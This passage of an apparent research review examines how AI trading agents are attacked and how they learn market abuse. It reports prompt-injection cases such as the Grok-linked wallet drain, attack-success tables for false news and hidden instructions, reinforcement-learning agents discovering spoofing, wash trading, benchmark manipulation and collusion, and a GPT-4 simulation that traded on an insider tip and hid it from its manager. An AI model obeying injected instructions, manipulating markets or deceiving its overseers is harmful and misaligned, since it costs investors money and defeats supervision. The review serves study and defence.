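Other studies assume different attackers and measure different things. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) altered headlines in ways a human reader would not see, on one day of a 14-month simulation. In that system, the language model decides which company a headline is about and scores how positive it is, and the trading program combines that score with a price forecast. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) fed invented crises and breakthroughs to agents that traded about 100 US stocks for a month. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly rewrote real news about Bitcoin, using the agent's reactions to choose the next changes. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of agents on four US stocks and Bitcoin over the first three months of 2026.

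| Study | Decisions affected | Effect on money |
|---|---|---|
| Rizvani and colleagues | One model misread 67% or 99% of altered headlines, depending on the method | Returns about 3% lower on average; at worst, 17.7 percentage points off the annual return |
| Yan and colleagues | No comparable rate | Monthly return of 5.26%, against 11.59% with real news |
| Liu and colleagues | 27% changed | Return of 22.27%, against 23.50% |
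| Na and colleagues | 19–22% moved to the attacker's choice by false news, 24–30% by hidden instructions | Typical successful attack changed final wealth by $0 |

Na and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in effectiveness between false evidence and injected instructions, which is the main reason to doubt that false evidence is always far more effective. They count only decisions that switched from another action to the trade the attacker wanted, which is a stricter test than Wang and Saxena's. They also placed their instructions inside otherwise genuine social media posts. The wide gap Wang and Saxena found may therefore depend on the agent they tested and how they wrote the attacks.

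The benefit of using a team also varied. The team tested by Na and colleagues that most closely matched the coordinator design had three analysts reporting to one decision-maker. With GPT-4.1, false news turned 6% of the available decisions into sales and 24% into purchases. With Qwen3, it turned 17% into sales and 67% into purchases. When the GPT-4.1 team decided by majority vote instead, false news caused almost no sales (0.7%), but 44% of attempts to cause a purchase succeeded. On many days one honest analyst already favoured buying, so the attacker needed to mislead only one more.

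Liu and colleagues' 27% amounts to 16 decisions out of 60. Part of their attack edits the agent's own instructions, which someone who can only post news could not do. Without that part, the number falls to 14. Several rival attacks they tested changed decisions yet raised the agent's return, in one case to 53%, which can happen when a rising Bitcoin price makes a mistaken decision profitable.

Yan and colleagues found that an agent with a fixed sequence of steps was steadier under false news than one that chose its own tools. It returned 5.83%, with much smaller swings. But it kept only 27% of its capital invested, compared with 69% for the other agent, so any mistake put less money at risk. They also compare its result with the other agent's result without false news, which makes it hard to tell how much the false news cost.

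### Real losses

The documented losses so far come mainly from agents that control cryptocurrency wallets. In May 2026 an X user reportedly obtained 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to the AI Incident Database, the user asked Grok to translate a coded message and pass it to Bankrbot, a program that carries out crypto transactions. The translation contained a payment order, which Bankrbot executed. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) valued the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. About 80% of the money was later returned, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

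CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* attributes the failure to Bankrbot treating Grok's public reply as an order to pay. Grok had translated a message, which is an ordinary task for a chatbot. The translation became dangerous because Bankrbot gave it the same authority as an instruction from the wallet's owner.

An earlier case is less clear. In March 2025 aixbt, a program that comments on crypto markets, lost about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reported that the program's own account said it had been "baited". Its maintainer denied this and told users that a hacker had broken into a control panel and queued two malicious replies, as The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* also reported. Na and colleagues cite the loss as an example of hostile input steering an agent. If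 the maintainer is right, the loss came from a break-in, and reading the news more sceptically would not have prevented it.

The threat extends beyond crypto enthusiasts. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes two active campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, in which instructions hidden on malicious websites caused agents to make unauthorised payments.

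None of these losses came from an agent that traded on false news. In the experiments where false news worked better than injected instructions, the agents could only buy, sell or hold. A wallet agent can send money to a stranger, so an attacker who gets it to obey one instruction gets the money immediately. Someone who deceives an agent into buying shares gains nothing unless they also hold a position that profits from the purchase.

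### From one deceived agent to a moved market

A $16,000 purchase would use up the sell orders near the current price if they totaled only $12,000, but it would have no visible effect on a share that trades billions of dollars a day. A thousand agents with the same funds would together buy about $16 million of stock, and the effect would depend on how quickly they bought and how quickly other traders placed new sell orders.

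Wang and Saxena argue that agents could well act together, because many read the same public feeds and run on a small number of models, which may have learned to judge credibility in similar ways. Their experiments offer some support, since the same false headlines changed the decisions of four models from three companies. A false post costs less than a cent to produce with a language model, however many agents read it.

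But Wang and Saxena gave all four models the same trading instructions and chose the headlines that had worked best on one of them. They did not simulate a market full of agents, and they do not know how many agents read any given feed. Their results also suggest that reactions would vary. On a set of event reports, success averaged 70% when they told the agent to trade aggressively and 28% when they told it to be conservative. Real agents also differ in what they own and when they next decide. Some might even buy after false bad news. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested agents on 409 sharp falls in large US stocks that followed bad news, and one based on Google's Gemini judged almost every fall an overreaction.

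The risk is therefore greatest when a share is thinly traded and many similar agents act within minutes of a post. The 2013 fall shows that false text can briefly move even the largest market, but it does not show how many language-model agents would have to act on such text to move it.

### Checking the source

Some defences inside the agent helped. Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of recent price movements and what had followed similar movements, and the share of changed decisions fell from 27% to 18%. Larger models could spot false indicators that clashed with real ones. A conservative trading policy cut the success rate of Wang and Saxena's attack to zero on stocks the agent would have held, but left it at 70% on stocks it was about to buy.

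Judging a report by its wording is much less promising. A true report of a chief executive's arrest and a false one can use the same words, so a filter that blocked the false report would also block the true one. The named source and urgent tone that made Wang and Saxena's false report effective are also normal in real breaking news. An agent that ignored reports with these features would miss the events its operator most wants it to catch.

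An agent can check where a report came from. The false story tweeted in 2013 never appeared on the Associated Press's own news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. A program that required the story to appear there before trading would have ignored the tweet, however convincing its wording. Wang and Saxena's earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), found none that both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets.

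In May 2015 someone filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon on EDGAR, the US regulator's filing system, and the shares rose 20%, according to the regulator's account cited in *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026). An authentic record of who submitted a document does not show that its contents are true. Attacks that used apparent agreement between sources succeeded 62% of the time, which suggests that counting sources does not help if one person controls them all. The agent needs confirmation from a source that obtained the information independently, which Wang and Saxena recommend but did not test.

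They also warn that checking takes time, and that the value of acting on news fades within seconds or minutes. But a small investor's agent may lose little by waiting for confirmation if it has no speed advantage. Wang reports that trading on headlines earned no excess return in a benchmark that replays them at their publication time. For operators who still want to trade immediately, Wang and Saxena propose limiting how much of the account can move on one unconfirmed report. A false post could still cause a bad trade, but not one that uses nearly all the agent's buying power.

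## How an agent told only to make money learns to manipulate

An agent can also manipulate a market itself. If its orders affect prices, training that rewards only profit can teach it to do this, even though nobody programmed it to or asked it to.

### Moving a benchmark at a loss

A benchmark is a published price or rate that contracts use to calculate payments. An invented example is the average price at which a commodity trades during a few minutes each afternoon. A learning agent trades the commodity for an account that also holds a $100 million position whose value follows the benchmark. If the agent buys heavily during those minutes, the benchmark rises by 0.1% and the position gains $100,000. The agent loses $50,000 on the purchases because it pays inflated prices and later sells for less. Its reward is the account's total profit of $50,000.

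The table also covers other amounts, assuming the benchmark rises in proportion to the amount bought and the trading loss grows with the square of that amount.

| Amount bought | Trading loss | Rise in benchmark | Gain on position | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Half | $12,500 | 0.05% | $50,000 | $37,500 |
| Full | $50,000 | 0.10% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| One and a half times | $112,500 | 0.15% | $150,000 | $37,500 |

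Early in training, the agent acts almost at random and sometimes buys during the benchmark minutes. Those days bring higher rewards on average, so it learns to buy in those minutes more often. Over many days it settles near the full amount, because buying more would cost more than it adds. The training process does not distinguish a purchase that anticipated a price rise from one that caused it.

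The result depends on what is included in the reward and whether the agent's trades move prices during training. If the firm rewarded the agent for its trading alone, the same purchases would score −$50,000 and the agent would learn to avoid them. An agent trained only on recorded prices would never learn the scheme, because its purchases would not move the recorded benchmark.

That second condition rules out some experiments that sound relevant. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained an agent they call a manipulator on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. They explicitly rewarded it for turnover, and therefore for rapid trading, and its trades could not move the recorded prices. The experiment shows how such a trader would have fared, but does not test whether an agent rewarded only for profit would become one.

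Random price moves also slow the learning. If the benchmark moves at random by about 0.1% during those minutes, the position gains or loses about $100,000 whatever the agent does. After 16 days of buying, the average reward would typically be within $25,000 of its true value, close enough to suggest that the purchases are profitable. With random moves of 1%, the agent would need 1,600 days for the same precision. A simulator can produce that many days quickly, though an agent trading live might never get them.

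*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) examines who pays for such a scheme. In its simulated market, the manipulator had a stake in a benchmark and traded with zero-intelligence programs, which ignore the order book. As in the invented example, the manipulator earned less from trading and much more from the benchmark. The traders' combined gains from the market fell. Their total rose once the manipulator's benchmark profit was added, but that profit came from outsiders with the opposite stake in the benchmark, who might never have traded in the market. The zero-intelligence programs could not notice the distortion and sell into it, as a real trader might.

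### Learning to spoof

Spoofing looks harder for an agent to discover, because it must place one order to make another succeed. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, November 2023) examined whether a market-making algorithm would discover it. The algorithm had no spoofing action. It could place ordinary limit orders at the best bid and ask, and it chose among them based on its current holding and whether the order book was buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. Its reward was expected wealth minus a penalty for holding too many or too few shares.

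When the algorithm holds more shares than it wants, it can post a sell order and wait, or it can first post a large buy order that makes the order book buy-heavy, so that the sell order fills sooner. Cartea and colleagues count the two orders together as spoofing, although each is innocuous alone.

The algorithm risks having its large buy order filled, which would leave it with even more shares to sell. This gives a market maker with a heavy penalty on its holdings a reason to avoid spoofing. Cartea and colleagues show that as the penalty falls, the best strategy is to spoof more often. A narrower spread reduces spoofing because the algorithm gains less by waiting to trade with a limit order, and spoofing never pays when the spread is zero.

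They also found that the best strategy sometimes profits if the large order fills, because the buy-heavy book lets the algorithm resell the shares quickly and earn the spread. Such an order misleads other traders, but it does not fit the usual description of spoofing as placing orders one intends to cancel.

Nasdaq data suggest that real markets offer the opportunity to profit from spoofing. In April 2023, buyers of Apple shares sent 0.525 market orders a second when the order book was buy-heavy and 0.060 when it was sell-heavy. Orders were smaller when the book was buy-heavy, averaging 62 shares against 146, but still added up to about 33 shares a second against 9. For Microsoft and Tesla, orders shrank so much that buyers took more shares per second from a sell-heavy book. Cartea and colleagues nevertheless report that a sell order was most likely to fill when the book was buy-heavy, and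 that for every stock they considered, spoofing was the best strategy for some range of penalties.

This is a mathematical result about the best strategy, so it applies to any algorithm good enough to find that strategy. It doesn't establish how much trading an algorithm would need to find it. It also assumes that other traders respond to false orders much as they do to genuine ones, and that they continue to do so. Cartea and colleagues relaxed the first part of that assumption and found that the result held as long as a false order had a meaningful chance of tilting the order book.

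In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College, found that an agent given the goal of maximising profit learned to spoof. He ran the agent in ABIDES, a simulated market in which many trading programs respond to one another. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), Byrd says that an agent can discover by chance that spoofing is its most profitable strategy if it is capable enough and other traders read the order book.

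*From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (Warlick, 2024), a student project that Byrd supervised, repeated the experiment with a neural network in place of the original agent's simple table of situations and actions. The new agent trained for 45 simulated days and then traded for five more. It too learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders, but it often found ways to make money without spoofing, perhaps because it was better at recognising patterns in the market maker's behaviour. Warlick doesn't report how often each happened. Still, agents rewarded for profit evidently do not all learn the same strategy, and a more capable learner may have a wider choice of honest ones.

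### Learning to slant social media posts

Byrd's 2025 experiment gave a learning agent a second way to influence other traders. Every 30 seconds or so, the agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and produced a number between −1 and 1. Software turned that number into a mood, such as "extremely negative", and instructed a small language model from Meta to write a post about the stock in that mood. The agent had no information about what the number meant. Its reward was the percentage change in its portfolio.

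About once a minute, a second program read a sample of posts, classified each as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. Both programs traded against recorded Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and a fund on five days. Byrd compared 180 runs in which the agent could post with 180 in which it could not.

The learning agent's average profit rose by roughly 50%, from about $533 to $803 per run, with increases for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent had learned to slant its posts so that the other program's trades would help it.

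The averages leave some doubt about that. The program that followed the posts lost only about $2.50 more per run, far less than the agent's extra $270. The program's trades may have moved prices in ways that let the agent profit from the recorded orders, which could not respond. But results also varied widely between runs, so chance could account for much of the $270 difference. Its standard error would be about $200 if the runs were independent.

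Byrd also tested the agent on the same hour of trading it had practised on. In an earlier check without posts, the agent made more than $500 on average in an hour it had practised on and about $20 in a new half-hour later the same day. Byrd charged no fixed trading costs, and the follower never learned to distrust the feed. The experiment is good evidence that an agent could discover information-based manipulation through a channel it does not understand, but the 50% figure is a poor guide to how much money this would make.

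### Buying slowly and selling at once

Two experiments from July 2026 use only real trades, with no false orders or posts. Both depend on a feature of price impact, which is how much a trade moves the price.

Suppose each purchase of 100 shares raises a $10.00 price by one cent, and every trade takes place halfway between the prices before and after it. A trader who makes ten such purchases pays an average of $10.05 and leaves the price at $10.10. If a trade's effect on the price is proportional to its size, selling all 1,000 shares in one order returns the price to $10.00 at an average of $10.05, and the trader breaks even. Now suppose the effect grows with the square root of size, so that one large sale moves the price less than many small purchases of the same number of shares. The single sale then lowers the price by only about three cents and averages $10.08, and the trader makes about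 $34.

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) built a market with this property and even stronger curvature. Their agent observed only the time, the price and its own holding, and had to finish with no shares. After 500 practice rounds, it bought steadily for 20 steps and sold everything at the last one. A rival method that was given the form of the price equation, but had to estimate its parameters from the same amount of data, lost money on average.

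The agent may not have worked this out from profit alone. Its reward at each step is the value of what it buys, minus a cost. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that this explains why it buys first, and when they reversed the sign, it sold first. Both orders make the same expected profit in their market, so much of the pattern that the agent appears to have discovered may come from the formula.

The profit was also small compared with ordinary price movements. With volatility based on Microsoft shares in April 2018, the agent's average gain over 1,000 test runs was statistically indistinguishable from zero, as was the gain from strategies calculated with perfect knowledge of the market. The agent's profit became statistically significant only when Tsaknaki and colleagues cut volatility to less than a fifth of that level.

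Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, used a cleaner reward, the return on the agent's portfolio after 2,000 simulated days. An evolutionary search tested many versions of a small neural network and made new ones from the best performers. The network traded among 20,000 simulated retail investors who tended to buy after prices rose.

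The winning network repeated a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for 26 days, then spent 38 days pushing the price up by simultaneously buying from and selling to itself, which is called wash trading. It then sold gradually over 130 days and waited for the price to recover. Its average return was 37.7%. The simulator assumed that wash trading raises prices, but the trained network earned slightly more when Zhou and colleagues switched that effect off, so the assumption did not drive the result.

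Price impact mattered much more. In a simplified mathematical version of the market, the cycles continued without any herd of retail investors but disappeared when impact was proportional to trade size. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite a large body of research finding that a trade's impact grows less than proportionally with its size, which gives the model's assumption some support. But their model also makes each trade's impact permanent, and they leave fading impact for later work. Zhou and colleagues' agent was also a large investor, holding about 15% of the shares at its peak.

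### What language-model agents have done

A language-model agent has learned about markets and market abuse before it starts trading, and it can trade for months without any training on its own profits. It may still choose to break rules when that would help with its task.

In 2023, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave an early demonstration using a simulation in which GPT-4 played an investment manager. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI deception, describes how the model learned from messages that the company was doing badly and received an insider tip from another employee. The model sometimes traded on the tip and hid this from its manager, after reasoning in writing that it could not admit the truth.

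The misconduct in this experiment was insider trading, which differs from market manipulation because it exploits secret information and need not distort a price. How often the model did it depended heavily on how strongly its instructions discouraged it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that GPT-4 produced a coherent story about a deceitful manager, which does not show that the model had formed its own aim to deceive.

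In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) later used an insider-trading scenario to study the internal activity of smaller open models. They found that patterns of activity differed between deceptive and compliant answers, but call the findings preliminary. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) studied market manipulation itself. They put ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated crypto exchange and assigned them roles. One was told to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. The agents chose their own messages and trades. In the run that Li and colleagues examined most closely, the agents carried the scheme from private planning to attempted exit. Li and colleagues state that this does not test whether a model would invent the scheme unprompted.

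*TradeGauntlet* comes closer to that test. In 1,680 simulated sessions, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did an ordinary job, either buying a fixed amount cheaply or acting as a market maker. They made a decision every minute for 12 minutes. Surveillance rules checked for several spoofing patterns and for trades between an agent's own orders.

The rules flagged no spoofing. All the alerts came from market making, when a new order from the model traded with one of its own orders still in the book. With no controls and no reminder about conduct, this happened in 10 of Sonnet's 30 sessions. Such trades can create a false impression of activity, but here they look more careless than deliberate. In a separate test, the experimenters asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy that would evade the rules, and it refused in all 240 rounds.

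These results are reassuring for agents used in this way. But neither model held an outside position that would profit if the price moved, and neither had been trained on the results of its trades. A model that refuses an explicit request to spoof might still pick up the pattern, as Byrd's agent did, if further training rewarded it for trading profit, but *TradeGauntlet* does not test this.

### Costs, competitors and live markets

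Trading costs affect some schemes more than others. In the benchmark example, extra costs would have to reach $50,000 to wipe out the gain, because the profit comes from a large position that the agent never has to trade. Even small fees on each trade could wipe out the profit of a strategy that earns fractions of a cent per share on thousands of trades. Several of these experiments leave out fees, so it is hard to tell which of the learned strategies would remain profitable with them.

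The lack of competitors who react is a bigger gap. Traders in recorded data cannot respond to an agent, so the agent can repeat a trick that real traders would soon notice. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own simulator. In Wang and colleagues' spoofing simulation, some traders kept reading the order book even after they had the chance to stop, which suggests that spoofing can survive some adaptation. But the spoofer followed a fixed rule and did not have to discover the tactic while its victims were also learning.

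Rival agents may make manipulation worse. Cartea and colleagues found that two learning market makers can coordinate their spoofing, and *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports simulations in which learning algorithms colluded.

None of these studies identifies a live agent that taught itself to manipulate a market. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because an exchange can see an agent's orders but not how it was trained. To identify such a case, an investigator would need the agent's reward function, its training records and some proof that nobody at the firm wanted it to manipulate the market.

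### Penalties and constraints in training

The most direct remedy is to change the reward:

reward = profit − penalty × suspicion

Suspicion is a score that a manipulation-detection program assigns, ranging from 0 for ordinary trading to 1 for a clear case of manipulation. The penalty exists only in the calculation that shapes the agent's behaviour, and nobody actually pays it.

If a detector flags the earlier agent's $50,000 benchmark scheme 60% of the time, a penalty of $80,000 costs the agent $48,000 on average, so manipulation is still slightly profitable. A penalty of $100,000 costs it $60,000 on average, which makes manipulation unprofitable. But if the detector also flags 4% of honest trades, each honest trade now carries an average penalty of $4,000. The agent then learns to give up an honest trade that would have earned $3,000. The firm loses that $3,000 every time the opportunity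 arises, so the cost of the penalty to the firm depends heavily on how often the detector flags honest trades.

Byrd's 2022 paper took this general approach, using a spoofing detector to guide the agent away from the behaviour. Warlick reports that both the original detector and a newer one were 99.9% accurate in the simulated market, but calls the remedy only a potential one and gives no figure for lost profit. This accuracy may not last if the agent keeps training against the same detector, because the reward then favours any profitable manipulation the detector misses.

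Developers can also remove the incentive. An agent whose reward leaves out the $100 million position has no reason to move the benchmark, although it also can't learn to reduce the position's risk. For a market maker, Cartea and colleagues' result suggests a heavier penalty on holdings, which would discourage spoofing but also lead the agent to hold fewer shares and pass up some legitimate trades. Their analysis shows the direction of the effect but doesn't estimate its size.

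A constraint forbids an action outright, however profitable it is. Tsaknaki and colleagues propose building a ban on manipulation into training, and Byrd suggests something similar for the content and timing of posts, but neither has tested it. The closest measurements come from *TradeGauntlet*, which constrained models that were already trained. Blocking certain orders stopped Sonnet from trading with itself and cut the amount it both bought and sold by about 15%. Most of the blocked orders exceeded a limit on how many prices the agent could quote at once and had nothing to do with self-trading. Honest market makers routinely quote many prices at once.

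A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced Sonnet's sessions with self-trades from 10 in 30 to 2 in 30, with no detectable loss of business. Haiku, which rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, lost about a fifth of its business after receiving it, and its conduct did not measurably improve.

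## How separate agents come to move prices together

Traders can all earn more if they all hold back from competing. Human traders usually have to communicate to sustain such an arrangement, but learning agents may not need to. Two agents owned by rival firms can influence each other through prices alone, and each can learn a strategy that is profitable only because the other has learned a matching one. The main evidence comes from two simulation studies by the same three economists. In one, agents earned extra profit by trading too cautiously, and in the other they inflated a price together and then sold.

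### The Q-learning update

The agents use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every situation it can recognise and a column for every order it can place. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates the total profit that will follow from placing that order in that situation. After each trade, the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

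- s is the situation and x is the order the agent placed.
- π is the profit from that order.
- s′ is the situation that followed, and max Q(s′, x′) is the highest Q-value in its row, which estimates how much the agent can earn from there.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future profit.
- α, also between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest experience. A high α makes the agent forget old experience quickly.

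Suppose an entry stands at $300, α is 0.1 and ρ is 0.95. The order earns $16 and leads to a situation whose best entry is $310. The new estimate is $16 + 0.95 × $310 = $310.50, so the entry rises to 0.9 × $300 + 0.1 × $310.50 = $301.05.

The agent usually places the order with the highest Q-value, but sometimes places a random one in case the table is wrong. The chance of a random order shrinks towards zero as training goes on. The formula has no term for other traders, so a rival affects the agent only by changing the agent's profit and the situation it faces next.

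### What two informed traders gain by holding back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put two such agents in a simulated market. Each period, the agents trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, and only they know what it will pay. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the agents' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them.

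In this invented example, which leaves out noise, everyone else expects the asset to pay $10.00, but the agents know it will pay $10.12. Each 100 shares they buy raises the price by one cent, and all trades take place at the final price.

| | Shares each agent buys | Price | Profit for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 400 | $10.08 | $16.00 |
| Three-quarters of the way to a cartel | 350 | $10.07 | $17.50 |
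| Perfect cartel | 300 | $10.06 | $18.00 |
| One agent breaks the cartel | 450 and 300 | $10.075 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

Under competition, neither agent can gain by changing its own order. A cartel would choose smaller orders because each agent's purchases raise the price the other pays. But an agent that expects its rival to keep to the cartel's order of 300 shares does best by buying 450, so the cartel needs something to discourage cheating.

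Dou and colleagues measure collusion on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel. With little noise, the agents averaged about 0.75. Their profits were roughly 10% higher than under competition, compared with about 12.5% higher for a perfect cartel of two.

### Punishment through the price

With little noise, the agents' responses to the previous period's price discouraged cheating. If that price had moved only moderately given the asset's value, both agents traded cautiously. If it had moved too far, both traded aggressively for a period or two, which cut their profits. In the example, an agent that breaks the cartel gains $2.25 once. If both then return to competition for two periods, it loses $2 in each, so cheating loses money overall. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy and knew of it in theory long before anyone trained an agent to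 trade.

The two agents came to trade cautiously without either working out what its rival had done. Early in training, when both placed random orders, aggressive trading earned the most. As random orders became rarer, the agents' aggressive orders met each other, prices moved sharply and the Q-values for aggressive trading fell. They fell furthest after moderate prices, because an aggressive order then led straight back to sharp prices and low profits. Eventually cautious orders had the higher Q-value after moderate prices, so both agents traded cautiously, which produced more moderate prices. After a sharp price, aggressive trading still had the highest Q-value, and this habit left over from earlier training served as the punishment for breaking from cautious trading.

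Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a surprise noise order that moved the price against both trained agents. When the order was about 0.25% of the size of an agent's usual order, the agents did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount in all three cases, and so punished each other for a price move that neither had caused.

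In another test, the experimenters forced one agent to place a larger order. That agent profited at the other's expense, and then both traded aggressively and lost money. The most convincing result was that the agents' extra profit disappeared when the experimenters retrained them without the previous price in their memory.

### Bad luck that an agent never corrects

When noise trading was heavy, the agents could infer little from the price about what the other had done, so punishment could not work. Profits still exceeded the competitive level because the agents had wrongly learned to avoid aggressive orders.

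An example that ignores future profit and keeps α at 0.1 shows how. An agent estimates that an aggressive order earns $16 and a cautious one $15. It places the aggressive order just as noise traders buy heavily, pays an inflated price and loses $84. The estimate drops to 0.9 × $16 − 0.1 × $84 = $6. The agent now prefers the cautious order, and the estimate stays at $6 unless the agent happens to try the aggressive order again at random. If the order had instead made $116, the estimate would have risen to $26. The agent would then have kept placing the order, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. Errors caused by bad luck are therefore more likely to last than errors caused by good luck. Larger orders lose more at an unlucky price, so the agent abandons those.

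When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade aggressively in this noisy market, it made more money and its rival did not respond, so the agent went unpunished. It still went back to its old order in the next period, because one good result was not enough to change its table.

This kind of collusion depends on poor learning. Two agents with α at 0.01 scored about 0.7 on the collusion scale, but two with α at 0.001, which averaged over far more experience, scored only about 0.2. When an agent with α at 0.001 faced one at 0.1, it scored 1.2, more than its share of a perfect cartel's profit, and its rival scored 0.1. A firm with a better algorithm therefore has good reason to break up the arrangement. Dou and colleagues reply that both firms lose if both upgrade. In their experiments, agents that could choose their own α settled on high values. A firm entering from outside would have no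 such history with the others.

When the simulated market had few information-insensitive investors, the agents never learned to punish, no matter how low the noise was. Any collusion in that case came from the learning bias.

### Who pays for the extra profit

The agents' gains came from different groups depending on the noise. These are average profits per period in the model's own units, with the market maker close to zero throughout:

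| Noise trading | Two agents together | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +108 | −108 | About 0 |
| 1,000 times higher | +108 | −88 | −20 |
| 2,500 times higher | +109 | +16 | −125 |

Most of these losses would occur even without collusion, because the agents know the asset's value and the others do not. The agents would earn a combined profit of about 98 if they competed, according to the model's formulas, so collusion added about 10.

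It also made prices less accurate. In the invented example, a price of $10.07 is five cents below the true value, compared with four under competition. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variance of the agents' combined orders divided by the variance of noise traders' orders. At low noise, a score of 0.75 implies orders about one-eighth smaller than under competition and informativeness about 23% lower. Their measure of liquidity, based on how much the market maker's holdings change when a noise trader's order arrives, falls by about 30%. This fall is less serious than it sounds, because other investors absorb nearly all the trading in this market and the market maker's holdings are small either way.

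### Inflating a price together

A cautious cartel keeps the price too close to its old level. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes the other study, in which agents did the opposite. Their added planning module estimated how today's orders would affect later opportunities. They traded alongside investors who follow trends and arbitrageurs with limited means to bet against wrong prices.

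According to Goldstein, the planning agents responded to a rise in an asset's value by pushing the price up further, then wound down their positions as the price returned to the true value. Agents with ordinary Q-learning did not produce this pattern. The planning agents could also do the reverse, driving a price too low.

In an invented example, two agents learn that a share priced at $10.00 is worth $10.10. Every 100 shares bought or sold move the price by one cent, and everyone who trades in the same step gets the same price. For every cent the agents' purchase adds to the price, trend followers buy enough to add another 1.5 cents, and they hold until the price falls.

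| Step | Trades | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | $10.00 |
| 2 | Agents buy 1,200 shares | $10.12 |
| 3 | Trend followers buy 1,800 | $10.30 |
| 4 | Agents sell their 1,200 | $10.18 |
| 5 | Trend followers sell, and the news becomes public | $10.10 |

The agents make six cents a share, or $72 in total. They could have made at most $25 by buying on the news and holding. Trend followers lose $360, most of which goes to whoever sold to them at $10.30.

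The scheme's profit depends on how strongly the trend followers react. If they add one cent for every cent the agents add, the agents sell at $10.12 and break even, and if they add half a cent, the agents lose $72. In this example, manipulation beats honest trading once the followers add about 1.2 cents for every cent the agents add. Dou reports that the simulated agents settled on creating bubbles when trend-following was strong. The threshold in any market would depend on how trades move prices and how quickly arbitrageurs respond.

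As the previous section described, a single agent can learn to inflate the price and sell. With two agents, each also risks the other selling first near the peak. If one sells its 600 shares at step 3, just after the followers have bought, it gets $10.24 a share and makes $72, twice what it would make under the joint plan. Its sale also lowers the price and may set off the followers' selling before the other agent gets out. Dou also points out that an agent that spoils the plan early is hard to punish because no large bubble has formed. The simulated agents overcame both problems with a more elaborate price trigger, again without communicating.

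### From the simulation to a live market

Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets. People may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it, but AI agents "do not know the difference between the two".

The agents in the collusion study see only the previous price, the previous value and the current value, so they cannot tell a simulation from a real market. That removes only one reason a laboratory result might not hold outside, because the agents will still learn something different if the real market is different. Their conduct depended heavily on the market around them. More noise replaced one form of collusion with another, and removing one number from their memory ended the collusion.

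Training time is one difference. In the collusion study, the agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If each period lasted a second, the shortest run would take more than three years of US trading days and the longest more than 8,000 years. At a thousand periods a second, the shortest would take less than a day and the longest more than eight years. A firm can train its agent much faster in its own simulator, but the simulator won't include its rivals' real agents, and the agents in the study learned their matching strategies by trading with each other.

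Those agents also faced the same opponent throughout. A real rival may retrain its agent, replace it or leave, which would make the old Q-values out of date. Collusion survived when Dou and colleagues gave the two agents different values of α, which suggests that it doesn't require identical programs. At low noise, though, collusion weakened as the number of agents rose from four to nine.

Human traders could disrupt the schemes if they learned to recognise them, unlike the trend followers in the manipulation study, which keep following trends however often they lose. But people may not learn to recognise the schemes. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that AI agents can learn how humans respond, while humans may be unable to anticipate the agents. Goldstein expects people to remain in the market because they have information that algorithms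 lack, and is studying how the two interact.

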